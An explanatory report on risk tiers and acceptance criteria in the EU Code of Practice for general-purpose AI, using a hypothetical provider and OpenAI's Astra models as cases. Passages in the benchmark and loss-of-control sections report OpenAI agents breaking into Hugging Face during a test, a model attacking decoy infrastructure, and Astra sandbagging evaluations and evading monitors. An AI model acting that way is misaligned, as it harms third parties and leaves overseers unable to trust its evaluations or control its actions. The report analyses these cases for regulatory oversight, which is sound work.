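# Risk tiers and acceptance criteria in the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

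## The AI Act, the Code and the two documents providers file

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments that companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. Its Safety and Security chapter ("the Code") covers the most capable general-purpose models, such as those that run ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. A company that signs this chapter commits to defining levels of risk that a model might reach, using those levels to decide whether it may release the model, and justifying each release to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises such companies. The Act calls such a company a "provider", which it defines as anyone who develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. The definition applies wherever the company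 is based, so American firms that sell in Europe are providers too.

### Which models pose systemic risk

The Code applies only to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which excludes most of them. Under the Act, a systemic risk is specific to "high-impact capabilities", has a significant impact on the Union market, and can spread at scale through the products that other firms build on the model. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models on record.

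That definition is hard to apply to a model still in training, so Article 51 of the Act adds a threshold for training computation. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which follows the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, sets it at 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers), counted across all the computation that went into training. The law presumes that a model above this threshold has high-impact capabilities. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines gives 10^23 operations, a hundredth of the threshold, as the rough mark at which a model counts as general-purpose. The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent.

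Because the threshold is fixed while the definition changes over time, the two can diverge. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code warned of this in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They had written the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under it, and they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 within a few years, many of them well behind the frontier. They asked the Commission to raise the threshold or give providers a quick way to contest the presumption. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary, but the July 2026 text keeps the original figure.

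The European Commission's *Article 52*, from the same consolidated text, sets out the procedure. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of it becoming known that the model will meet it. The duty to notify often arises before the model meets the condition. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a copy of the passage in the Act's preamble that explains the rule, says that developers plan large training runs and allocate the computing resources up front.

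Suppose an invented company, Velmora, plans a training run of 3 × 10^25 operations. It knows the run will cross the threshold once it has reserved the hardware, so on a natural reading its two weeks to notify the Commission start then, perhaps months before it has a model to test. Velmora may argue in its notice that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra obligations end when Velmora learns of the decision. If the Commission rejects it, the obligations count from the day the model met the threshold, so a weak challenge does not delay them.

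### Four duties in general words

For models above the threshold, Article 55(1) adds four duties, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* gives in full. The provider must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. And it must provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

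Article 55(1) lists these duties in four short points, none of which sets a limit on acceptable risk. A provider must reduce the danger of its model helping someone attack a power grid, for example, but the paragraph does not specify how far it must reduce that danger before releasing the model.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and providers of models on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced.

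### Who wrote the Code and who signed it

The Act lets providers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until the EU has a harmonised technical standard. The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), 13 independent experts developed it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including model providers, academics and civil society groups. Of its three separately authored chapters, Transparency and Copyright are for every provider of a general-purpose model, while Safety and Security is only for the few with systemic-risk models.

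Three chairs (Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake) and six vice-chairs led the work on that last chapter over nine months. Their chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* turns the four duties into ten commitments, and each commitment into numbered "Measures" that describe what a signatory will do. The drafters list guidance on how to demonstrate compliance as an objective, but they state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

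The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories on 9 September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. It notes separately that xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the Code, according to UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* (2025). ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) reports that Meta said taking part could harm AI innovation in Europe. Meta later joined a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, which does not concern systemic risk, according to Bug's *I Meta prihvaća nova europska pravila za označavanje AI generiranih slika*. Meta must still comply with Article 55 and demonstrate compliance by another adequate means for any systemic-risk model it places on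 the EU market.

The Commission's page now lists 21 signatories, fewer than the 26 counted on 1 August 2025 in Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Some firms may have withdrawn, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* on signing allows at any time, or they may still be signatories but unlisted, since the Commission publishes names only with the signatory's agreement. The same FAQ makes the safety chapter optional for providers that neither have a systemic-risk model nor intend to build one, so being listed does not prove that a company took on the safety commitments. The large developers probably did, since the Commission flags only xAI's signature as partial.

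### The Framework and the Model Report

A signatory of the safety chapter prepares two main documents for the AI Office. The first, the Safety and Security Framework, covers the provider as a whole. It sets out when the company will test its models, which risk tiers it has defined, how it uses them to decide whether a risk is acceptable, what safeguards each tier requires, and who in the company is responsible for the result. A risk tier is a level of systemic risk, defined at least by what a model can do, and the company can measure a particular model against it. Tiers are one kind of acceptance criteria, the Code's term for the standards a provider uses to decide whether risks are acceptable.

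The Safety and Security Model Report applies the rules to a particular model. The Code requires it to contain, among other things, the evaluation results, a description of the safeguards, and a detailed justification of why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. One report may cover several models if the provider's work on one can't be understood without reference to the others.

The two documents are like a bank's lending policy and its file on a particular loan. The policy sets the income and collateral a borrower needs, and the file shows that this borrower had them. An auditor needs the policy to judge whether the standard is any good and the file to check whether the bank followed it. The AI Office likewise receives both documents, the Framework unredacted and the Model Report with only the redactions that national security law requires. The public gets at most summaries, and only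 as far as publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

Several AI companies had already published policies like the Framework before the EU's Code, under names such as "responsible scaling policy" or "preparedness framework". A speaker in the talk *The EU Code of Practice* treats "Framework" as the Code's name for these policies. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote a complete sample Framework for a hypothetical developer. METR drew mainly on the Code but warns that the sample may not fully adhere to it.

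### The four-step cycle

Measure 1.2 of the Code connects the two documents through a procedure that the provider runs on each model. It has four steps:

1. Identify the systemic risks that stem from the model.
2. Analyse each of them.
3. Determine whether they are acceptable.
4. If they are not, put safety or security mitigations in place and start again from step 1.

Part of the first step is open. The provider draws up its own list of risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, then works out which of them are systemic for this model. The other part is fixed, because every signatory has to assess four specified systemic risks whatever its own list looks like:

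- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model enables attacks or accidents with such materials, for instance by making a weapon much easier to develop.
- **Loss of control:** humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

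The provider must define risk tiers for these four risks. It may use other acceptance criteria only for additional risks it has identified itself, and only where tiers don't suit them.

Suppose Velmora has signed the chapter and divided cyber offence into three tiers in its Framework. In step 1 it writes scenarios for how the harm could happen. In one, a criminal group with modest skills uses the model to find unknown flaws in hospital software and write working attacks. In step 2 it collects evidence from outside the model (such as past incidents or what rival models can already do), tests the model on hacking tasks, traces the path from capability to harm, and estimates how likely and severe that harm would be. The estimate can be a probability distribution, but Samwald and colleagues also accept a verbal grade such as "moderate" or "critical".

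In step 3, Velmora compares these findings with the criteria in its Framework. It includes a safety margin to allow for uncertainty, since the tests may have missed something or users may find a way around a safeguard. If the risk is unacceptable, Velmora might limit the model's cyber functions to customers it has vetted. It then repeats the whole process, not just step 3. The Code doesn't explain why, but a good reason is that a safeguard changes which scenarios are worrying. Once only vetted customers can use the cyber functions, the obvious ways to get access are to steal a customer's account or a copy of the model. Velmora may not have considered either closely in its first round of scenarios.

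A provider must complete the full cycle before it places the model on the market, and again later if, for example, a serious incident undermines the original justification. It can reuse the parts of an earlier assessment that still apply. Between full cycles, it runs lighter tests at trigger points it has set in its Framework, such as a given amount of training compute. The provider itself makes the determination in step 3, and the AI Office does not approve the release at any step of the cycle.

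### Safety cases and conditional safety arguments

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For example, the owner of a Ferris wheel who wants to open at a town fair might claim that the wheel is safe for forty passengers in moderate wind. That claim depends on narrower claims that the frame can carry the load, the welds are sound, and the operator will stop the wheel if the wind picks up. Each needs its own evidence, such as a load test, an inspection record or a working wind gauge. The owner also has to explain why all this evidence, taken together, supports the claim about forty passengers. An inspector can then challenge any parts of the explanation that seem weak.

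A conditional safety argument has a separate line of reasoning for each possible result, written before the result is known. For example, a village that opens its frozen lake to visitors every January can write its safety rules in November, before it knows how thick the ice will be. If the ice measures under ten centimetres, the village fences off the lake, and visitors are safe because nobody stands on it. If the ice is thicker, skaters may go out, and they are safe because the ice will bear them and a patrol checks it each morning. The measurement determines which argument applies, and the village must then make sure that the fence is up or that the patrol does its checks. Writing the rules in November prevents anyone from picking the more convenient argument in January, when paying visitors are waiting.

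A provider might argue that its AI model is safe because it cannot carry out a serious cyber-attack, even for a determined user. If tests show that it can, the provider needs another argument, for example that its safeguards prevent attackers from using that capability. The provider first writes a Framework that sets out risk tiers, then a Model Report that applies them to test results. Whether the Code turns an argument of the form "if the model can do X, then Y must hold" into a commitment that a regulator could enforce depends on what the Code obliges the provider to write and what follows if the provider departs from it.

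## Defining the risk tiers

A provider needs risk tiers before it can write its rules for accepting risk. Measure 4.1, point (1), of the Code sets the conditions for defining the tiers.

### What a set of tiers must contain

A provider writes a separate set of tiers for each systemic risk it has identified, so the tiers for biological weapons do not cover cyber offence. Samwald and colleagues require the tiers in each set to describe capabilities, be measurable, and include "at least one systemic risk tier that has not been reached by the model".

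The Code requires a provider to define each risk tier by capabilities, meaning what a skilled person can get the model to do. The provider may also include propensities (what the model tends to do), risk estimates and other suitable metrics. One advantage of starting with capabilities is that a provider can test them before release, but can't control how many attackers there are or how well their targets defend themselves. Propensities are also easier to change than capabilities, since someone who steals a model can retrain it to stop refusing requests.

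This wording leaves some room for abuse. A provider could define a tier that a model reaches only if it is both able and inclined to evade its monitors. A model that was able but not inclined to do so would stay in the tier below, and the provider would never have to plan for that inclination changing. The rule on capabilities alone does not exclude such a tier, but the AI Office would have grounds to object, because tiers must also be "appropriate" and the provider has to justify them in its Framework.

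Measure 4.1 does not specify how exact a measurement has to be. OpenAI sets a useful standard in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, where it counts a capability as measurable if it can build or adopt evaluations that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". By that standard, a test's scores have to rise as the danger rises.

The provider has to plan ahead because its Framework must include a tier it has not yet reached and outline safeguards for that tier. The provider must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on forecasts made with other providers, but the provider has to explain its assumptions. METR's sample Framework gives these timelines their own section. If a provider's best model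 were already in the top tier, the provider would have no higher tier to forecast or describe safeguards for.

A provider could easily meet this condition by adding a tier that no model will ever reach, such as "disables every computer on Earth within a minute". The main obstacle is again the requirement that tiers be "appropriate".

Only risks outside the four specified ones can qualify for criteria other than tiers. Suppose Velmora finds that its model gives voters less accurate answers about small parties than about large ones, and concludes that the effect is big enough to be a systemic risk to fundamental rights. Capability tiers would measure the wrong thing, because this problem is not a skill that grows from one model to the next. Velmora could instead set a maximum gap in accuracy between parties. It would still have to use tiers for cyber offence, one of the four specified risks,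 even if it thought they were a poor fit.

### Four ways to draw the line

The Code lets the provider choose how to express a tier. The provider could use a description in words, a benchmark score, the result of a study on human volunteers, or an estimate of risk.

A risk tier defined in words can closely describe the harm. OpenAI places a model at "High" in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets. A security expert can see why that would be bad, and the description still applies when the tests change. But words like "reasonably" are open to interpretation. Assessors could disagree about whether a hospital is reasonably hardened if it installs updates every month and trains its staff to spot fraudulent emails. When a release depends on the answer, the provider's own staff decide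 which assessor is right.

A benchmark score is less open to dispute, because the provider fixes a set of tasks and a pass mark, and anyone who has the tasks can repeat the measurement. But benchmarks can become less informative over time, as OpenAI found with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score shows that the model can complete the hardest task, but not how far its ability extends beyond that. OpenAI also worried about contamination, meaning that the model might have seen the answers in training. It therefore built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. If its Framework had defined a tier as "scores 80% on ExploitBench", OpenAI would have had to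 rewrite the tier to change the test.

A test score can also overstate a model's skill if the model cheats. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber test, ExploitGym, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then added decoys to the hardest tasks from that test to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, attacked the decoys in 56% of tests when OpenAI ran it without its normal safeguards, while Astra never attacked them.

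Models can also underperform. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without the monitors noticing. OpenAI says its evidence comes largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade the monitors, so this does not prove that Astra hides its abilities unprompted. But a tier based on a score depends on the model performing as well as it can, and the provider may not be able to tell whether it did.

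Even an accurate test score can become a poor guide to the harm a model could do, because the score stays the same when the world changes. A model that finds software flaws becomes less useful to criminals if software makers start using AI to patch those flaws within hours, and more useful if hospitals connect thousands more devices to the internet.

In a human-uplift study, researchers give two groups the same task, let only one group use the model, and compare the results. This suits a risk like biological weapons, where the worry is that someone with little training could do what used to take a specialist. OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry is based on uplift. A model meets it by giving novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. If OpenAI instead compared each new model with the tools available at its release,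 the baseline would include the previous year's models, and a series of small increases could add up to a large danger without any one of them looking meaningful.

Uplift studies have mostly practical drawbacks. They are slow, and they use volunteers rather than terrorists. Researchers also cannot let the volunteers finish making a weapon, so they have to test harmless steps and guess at the rest. Because the studies measure people using a model, they reveal little about what a model can do on its own.

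An estimate of risk comes closest to what a regulator wants to know. Samwald and colleagues suggest one format that pairs a range of probabilities with a range of damage in euros. Suppose Velmora thinks that 20 criminal groups would use its model against hospitals and that each has a 5% chance per year of a major success. It should expect an average of one major attack a year. If the chance is 1%, it should expect one every five years. Testing the model won't settle which figure is right, because the answer depends on how skilled the groups are and how well the hospitals are defended. That is a fair reason to use risk estimates to supplement capabilities, not replace them.

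A provider can also combine these methods. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of its Framework under the Code, describes tiers in words and uses test scores as evidence. OpenAI decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model may have reached a tier. Some tests can help rule a tier out, but a high score does not prove that the model has reached it. OpenAI therefore also considers work by human experts and outside testers before making a "holistic judgment".

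A holistic judgment avoids some of the mistakes that a pass mark alone would cause, but it makes OpenAI harder to hold to its own tier. If the pass mark is 10 tasks and the model solved 12, the AI Office can see that the model passed. To challenge a holistic judgment, the Office would have to show that OpenAI weighed the evidence badly.

### Velmora's three cyber tiers

Velmora decides to express its cyber tiers in numbers:

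- **Tier 1:** the model solves at least 50% of hacking tasks that take an expert up to an hour. Velmora's current model has reached this tier.
- **Tier 2:** the model solves at least 20% of a set of 50 tasks that take an expert a working day or more.
- **Tier 3:** the model completes a full simulated network attack unaided in at least 1 of 10 runs.

These tiers appear to meet all three conditions. They describe capabilities, Velmora can measure them, and the model has not yet reached two of them. The time a task takes an expert is a sensible measure because a task that takes all day usually has many steps that depend on each other, as a real break-in does.

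Velmora should still explain in words what each tier means. Its hospital scenario involves a criminal group with modest skills, and Tier 2 might mean that the model can replace the specialist such a group can't recruit. If the 50 tasks leak online and end up in training data, Velmora can use that explanation to decide what the replacement tasks have to test.

The numbers also have weaknesses. Tasks that take between an hour and a day belong to no tier, so a model could solve every four-hour task Velmora can devise and stay in Tier 1. A model might also reach the tiers out of order. For example, it could complete the network attack, which may offer several ways in, but fail most of the day-long tasks. Velmora needs a rule for that case, and the cautious choice is to assign the highest tier the model reaches.

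Chance affects the results too. To reach Tier 2, a model has to solve 10 of the 50 tasks. If it has a 20% chance of solving each one, independently of the others, it will fall short of 10 about 44% of the time.

Tier 3 is noisier because a model that succeeds in 5% of its attempts has only about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95^10) of succeeding at least once in ten runs. Velmora would miss it more often than not. An attacker who ran the same model fifty times would have a 92% chance of at least one success. The safety margin the Code requires has to allow for such errors.

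### The tiers that signatories have published

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has three tiers for each of three specified risks, and none for the fourth. In shortened form, they are:

| Risk | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Help no better than public resources, or material help with known attack methods | Substantial uplift to small organisations, for example by automating attacks on reasonably hardened targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or devises and runs novel attacks, without human help |
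| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Minimal advantage over search engines, or minor uplift to experts | Meaningful help for novices in creating known biological or chemical threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the making of a biological threat unaided |
| Loss of control | Reliable on complex tasks but below expert level; deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted cases | Broadly equal to an expert; can reliably evade detection | Better than top experts at most complex projects; monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion |
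| Harmful manipulation | None published | None published | None published |

Much of this comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, whose current wording predates the Code by three months. Its "High" threshold covers capabilities that significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and its "Critical" threshold covers those that create a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. Tier 3 for cyber offence repeats the Critical threshold for cybersecurity almost word for word, and Tier 3 for weapons repeats the one for biology and chemistry.

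The two documents define the harm differently, though. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Frontier Governance Framework includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Its financial threshold is at least a hundred times lower, yet the top tiers are the same. An attack that shut down a chain of hospitals could exceed the lower threshold without requiring any of the skills in Tier 3. Tier 2 is therefore very important for the Code's purposes, and its description depends on terms such as "substantial" and "reasonably hardened".

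The weapons tiers are narrower than the risk they are meant to cover, because Tiers 2 and 3 include only biological and chemical threats. OpenAI explains that building a nuclear weapon requires classified knowledge, fissile material and specialised equipment, and that it cannot fully study the subject outside a classified setting. Those are decent reasons to worry less about nuclear weapons, but they are better reasons for making a nuclear tier hard to reach than for leaving it out.

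The gap on harmful manipulation is wider. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may suit this risk better than testing before it. The argument has some merit, because an influence campaign depends on accounts, audiences and repetition, and laboratory tests of a model capture little of that. The older policy may also have left OpenAI with less to build on, because it tracks only capabilities whose harms would be immediate or impossible to prevent or repair. A slow distortion of public opinion does not fit that description well.

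But manipulation is one of the four specified risks, so a provider cannot avoid defining tiers for it by arguing that tiers don't suit manipulation. Unless the full Framework contains manipulation tiers that the public summary leaves out, OpenAI has not met point (1) for this risk.

OpenAI has tiers for loss of control, but it describes them as exploratory except where they concern AI self-improvement. A Tier 2 model can "reliably" evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods, including monitoring of its written reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra could underperform without being detected, and that it could "sometimes" evade internal monitors when asked to carry out certain kinds of sabotage. An assessor could use that evidence to argue for or against placing Astra in Tier 2, depending on how they interpret "reliably".

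The Preparedness Framework has a more exact threshold for part of this risk. One sign that a model is Critical for self-improvement is that it produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeps doing so for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator because it can measure the acceleration only after it has lasted for months. The framework also gives a leading indicator, which is an AI agent that does research better than any human scientist.

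Other signatories also have thresholds in their own policies. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares several of these policies with the Code, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (version 2.2, May 2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (version 3.0, September 2025). Anthropic regards the Frameworks that the Code requires as building on its scaling policy. It has also published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it presents as its response to SB 53, California's frontier AI transparency law. OpenAI uses one public document for both the Californian law and the Code. Whichever documents a company publishes, a threshold counts under Measure 4.1 only if it is in the Framework that the AI Office receives.

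### GPT-6 Astra at the top of the scale

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. Under the Preparedness Framework's guideline for Critical, OpenAI should halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Many other Astra workloads were still on hold until they met new security rules. The largest planned training run was also on hold, and OpenAI restarted it on 28 August.

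On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. Besides the benchmark results, it cited tests led by human experts against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found unknown flaws in the browser and combined them into an attack. Opening a single file triggered the attack, which escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, Astra chained several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. On the new V8 test, it also found and used two unknown flaws that were not part of the exercise.

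OpenAI released the model two days later. It planned to limit advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first. It reported that, in its tests of attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also added monitoring that can stop the model if it appears to be taking unauthorised actions.

The threshold that Astra met is also Tier 3 for cyber offence, the highest tier in OpenAI's public summary. Point (1) requires at least one tier that the model has not reached. On a plain reading of the Code, OpenAI therefore needed a fourth cyber tier before it placed Astra on the EU market.

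There is no public sign that OpenAI has written one. In its August post, OpenAI said it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to better reflect the capabilities of future models, but it named no new level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite already under way. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes new processes such as safety cases and a safety review before a model advances to the next stage. These may protect people better than another tier would, but they don't satisfy point (1), which requires tiers for cyber offence whatever else a provider does.

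The Preparedness Framework may use different definitions, as OpenAI notes in the newer document, but the two cyber descriptions match. The attacks that put Astra at Critical therefore also put it in Tier 3, even if, as OpenAI might reply, "Critical" is a label from its own policy and has no effect under the Code.

A provider has to describe the safeguards it would need "once each systemic risk tier is reached", so a model must reach the tier before the safeguards apply. A provider would reverse this order if it claimed that its model had not reached Tier 3 because the version most customers get refuses advanced cyber requests. If refusals could move a model back below Tier 3, the provider would no longer have to keep the refusals that put it there.

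A subtler defence is that no OpenAI model had reached Tier 3 when the company wrote its tiers, so they met the condition at the time. But the condition refers to "the model", and a provider has to decide whether the risks are acceptable for each model it assesses. A scale that meets the condition for GPT-5.6 Sol may therefore not meet it for Astra. Samwald and colleagues also ask readers to interpret the chapter in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk. Running out of tiers works against that purpose, because a provider most needs to plan for further risk when its models are becoming most dangerous.

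OpenAI's next cyber model suggests that a tier above Critical could be useful, contrary to the defence that another tier would add nothing once a model can break into many hardened systems by itself. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the company released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers on 5 November and gave it the same rating as Astra.

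By OpenAI's account, its researchers used the newer model, GPT-6 Cyber, to find 81 unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. They also used it to develop working attacks for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. The expert tests that OpenAI described for Astra involved one browser and one operating system. These were different exercises, so the results don't prove that GPT-6 Cyber is the stronger model. Still, a rating that covers both a few successful attacks and several hundred is a poor guide to how strong the safeguards should be. A fourth tier could, for example, cover models that find exploitable flaws in widely used software faster than the makers can fix them.

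OpenAI's best answer would be that the fourth tier exists but isn't public. The Frontier Governance Framework is only a summary, and OpenAI must give the AI Office any update to the full version within five business days of confirming it. The AI Office should therefore be able to tell whether OpenAI added a tier before releasing Astra.

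## Deciding what level of risk is acceptable

Risk tiers sort models by what they can do, but a provider also has to decide what to do with a model in each tier. If Velmora's next model solves 12 of the 50 day-long hacking tasks, it is in Tier 2. Velmora still needs a rule for whether it may sell a Tier 2 model, to whom, and with what protection. Measure 4.1 requires the provider to describe that rule in its Framework (point 2) and to justify how following it "ensures" that the risks are acceptable (point 3).

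### From a tier to a decision

Measure 1.1, point (2)(b), also requires the Framework to give a high-level description of the safeguards the provider would need once a model reaches each tier. Samwald and colleagues divide these into safety mitigations, such as filtering the model's answers or limiting who can use it, and security mitigations, which stop people from stealing the model or getting into the systems that hold it.

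Velmora writes the following rule for cyber offence:

- **Tier 1:** Velmora may sell the model to anyone, provided it has trained the model to refuse harmful requests and monitors its use for signs of hacking.
- **Tier 2:** Velmora may sell the model only if it limits advanced cyber functions to vetted customers, hired testers have spent 300 hours failing to get around that limit, and its security can keep out an organised criminal group.
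- **Tier 3:** Velmora will not sell the model. Its own staff may use it, but only on isolated computers and with security that can keep out a foreign intelligence service.

Tier 3 needs safeguards even though Velmora won't sell the model, because someone could steal it. The model could also do damage from inside the company, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during a test. Measure 4.2 therefore covers developing and using a model as well as selling it.

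Because the description only has to be "high-level", Velmora could have written "appropriate access controls" for Tier 2. That might satisfy the Measure, but the AI Office would struggle to show later that Velmora had left out a safeguard. It can, however, check whether access is "limited to vetted customers" by trying to open an account.

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory goes ahead only if it has determined that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, or if the signatory can reasonably foresee that they soon won't be, it must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model, as necessary, and repeat the four-step cycle with more safeguards. So if Velmora's model solves 9 of the 50 tasks with a month of training left, Velmora should start preparing the Tier 2 safeguards now.

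### Too weak to be dangerous, or safely contained

Velmora can claim that its model is too weak to be dangerous, because the model is below Tier 2 and the criminal group in the hospital scenario would still need a specialist. Velmora has to test that claim with the safeguards switched off, since a model that refuses to hack may still be able to. The claim still holds if the model is stolen, unless the thief can train it further.

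Alternatively, Velmora can accept that the model has reached Tier 2 and claim that the safeguards keep the risk acceptable. That claim depends on the vetting, the filters and the security all working for as long as the model is in use. It also needs different evidence, because a hacking benchmark doesn't test whether a customer can trick the filter. Measure 5.1 requires safety mitigations to be robust enough against people who try to defeat them, given how the provider distributes the model. A provider that publishes its model for anyone to download would struggle to show this, because users can retrain their own copies to stop refusing requests.

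A provider whose models keep improving will eventually have to stop arguing that they are too weak to pose an unacceptable risk and argue instead that it has contained the risk. OpenAI has already made this change for cyber offence, where GPT-6 Astra meets the description of OpenAI's highest published tier.

### Why the safeguards are enough

Point (3) is the most demanding part of Measure 4.1. A provider could easily argue in a circle, saying that the risk is acceptable because the Tier 2 safeguards are in place, and that those safeguards are sufficient because the Framework lists them for Tier 2. To avoid this, the provider has to say how much harm it would tolerate and why the safeguards keep it below that level.

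Velmora can start from its risk estimate for the hospital scenario. The lower of its two figures is a 1% chance per year for each of 20 criminal groups, which means an unprotected Tier 2 model would lead to one major attack every five years. If Velmora decides it can tolerate one every 50 years, its safeguards have to cut the risk by 90%. They would do this if vetting shut out 18 of the 20 groups.

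If each group's chance is really 5%, the two groups that get through would cause an average of 0.1 attacks a year, five times what Velmora said it would tolerate. To meet its limit, Velmora would have to cut the risk by 98%, which means letting through an average of only 0.4 groups.

The inputs are guesses, but an outsider can see where to disagree. A security expert might think there are 60 groups, and a hospital director might think that one attack in 50 years is too many. The Code does not require a calculation like this. Velmora could instead write that its safeguards reduce the risk from "critical" to "moderate" and that it accepts moderate risks, but it would still have to explain why a moderate risk to hospitals is acceptable.

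### Adding the risks together

Points (2) and (3) also apply to "the overall systemic risk" of the model. Neither explains how to combine a cyber risk with a biological one, and nobody has a good general method for doing so.

Small risks add up, so the simplest rule, which is to accept the overall risk if each separate risk is acceptable, can allow too much risk. If a model has a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe in each of the four specified areas, and the four are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 1 − 0.99^4, or about 3.9%, which someone who would accept 1% might well refuse.

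A provider could instead set a limit for total risk and divide it among the individual risks. Capability tiers don't allow this because they are ranks, so Tier 2 for cyber offence can't be added to Tier 1 for biological weapons. Probabilities and damages can be added up, but only if the provider has estimated them in a common unit, and it is unclear how to express the harm from a manipulated election in euros or deaths. Providers are also far from having these estimates. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored the companies' published policies, found none that expressed its risk tolerance as a product of severity and probability.

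The risks can also make each other worse. A model that can break into networks and evade its monitors might escape the provider's systems, and a provider that assesses cyber offence and loss of control separately could miss this. The same trick might also get past both the hacking filter and the biology filter, so a provider that counts on at least one of them holding could be wrong.

Velmora decides that each risk must be acceptable on its own, and that a committee must also review scenarios in which two or more risks occur together. This review should catch some of the interactions, but the committee will still have to judge how much total risk is too much.

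### The safety margin

The Code requires providers to leave a safety margin when they apply their acceptance criteria. The margin must be "appropriate" for the risk and take three sources of uncertainty into account. Similarly, a bridge that engineers expect to hold 25 tonnes may have a 10-tonne limit for lorries, because some lorries will be overloaded, the steel will rust, and the engineers may have made a mistake.

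The source of the risk may change after the assessment. For example, a customer might connect Velmora's model to better hacking tools and find that it can now solve tasks it failed in the laboratory.

Assessments can also understate the risk. The Code gives the example of under-elicitation, where testers fail to draw out everything the model can do, perhaps because they had too little time or wrote poor prompts. The Code also mentions the historical accuracy of similar assessments, so a provider whose past tests underestimated risk should expect new ones to do the same.

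Finally, the safeguards may fail because people get around them or switch them off, or because the model subverts them. If a filter stops 99% of attempts to misuse a model, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

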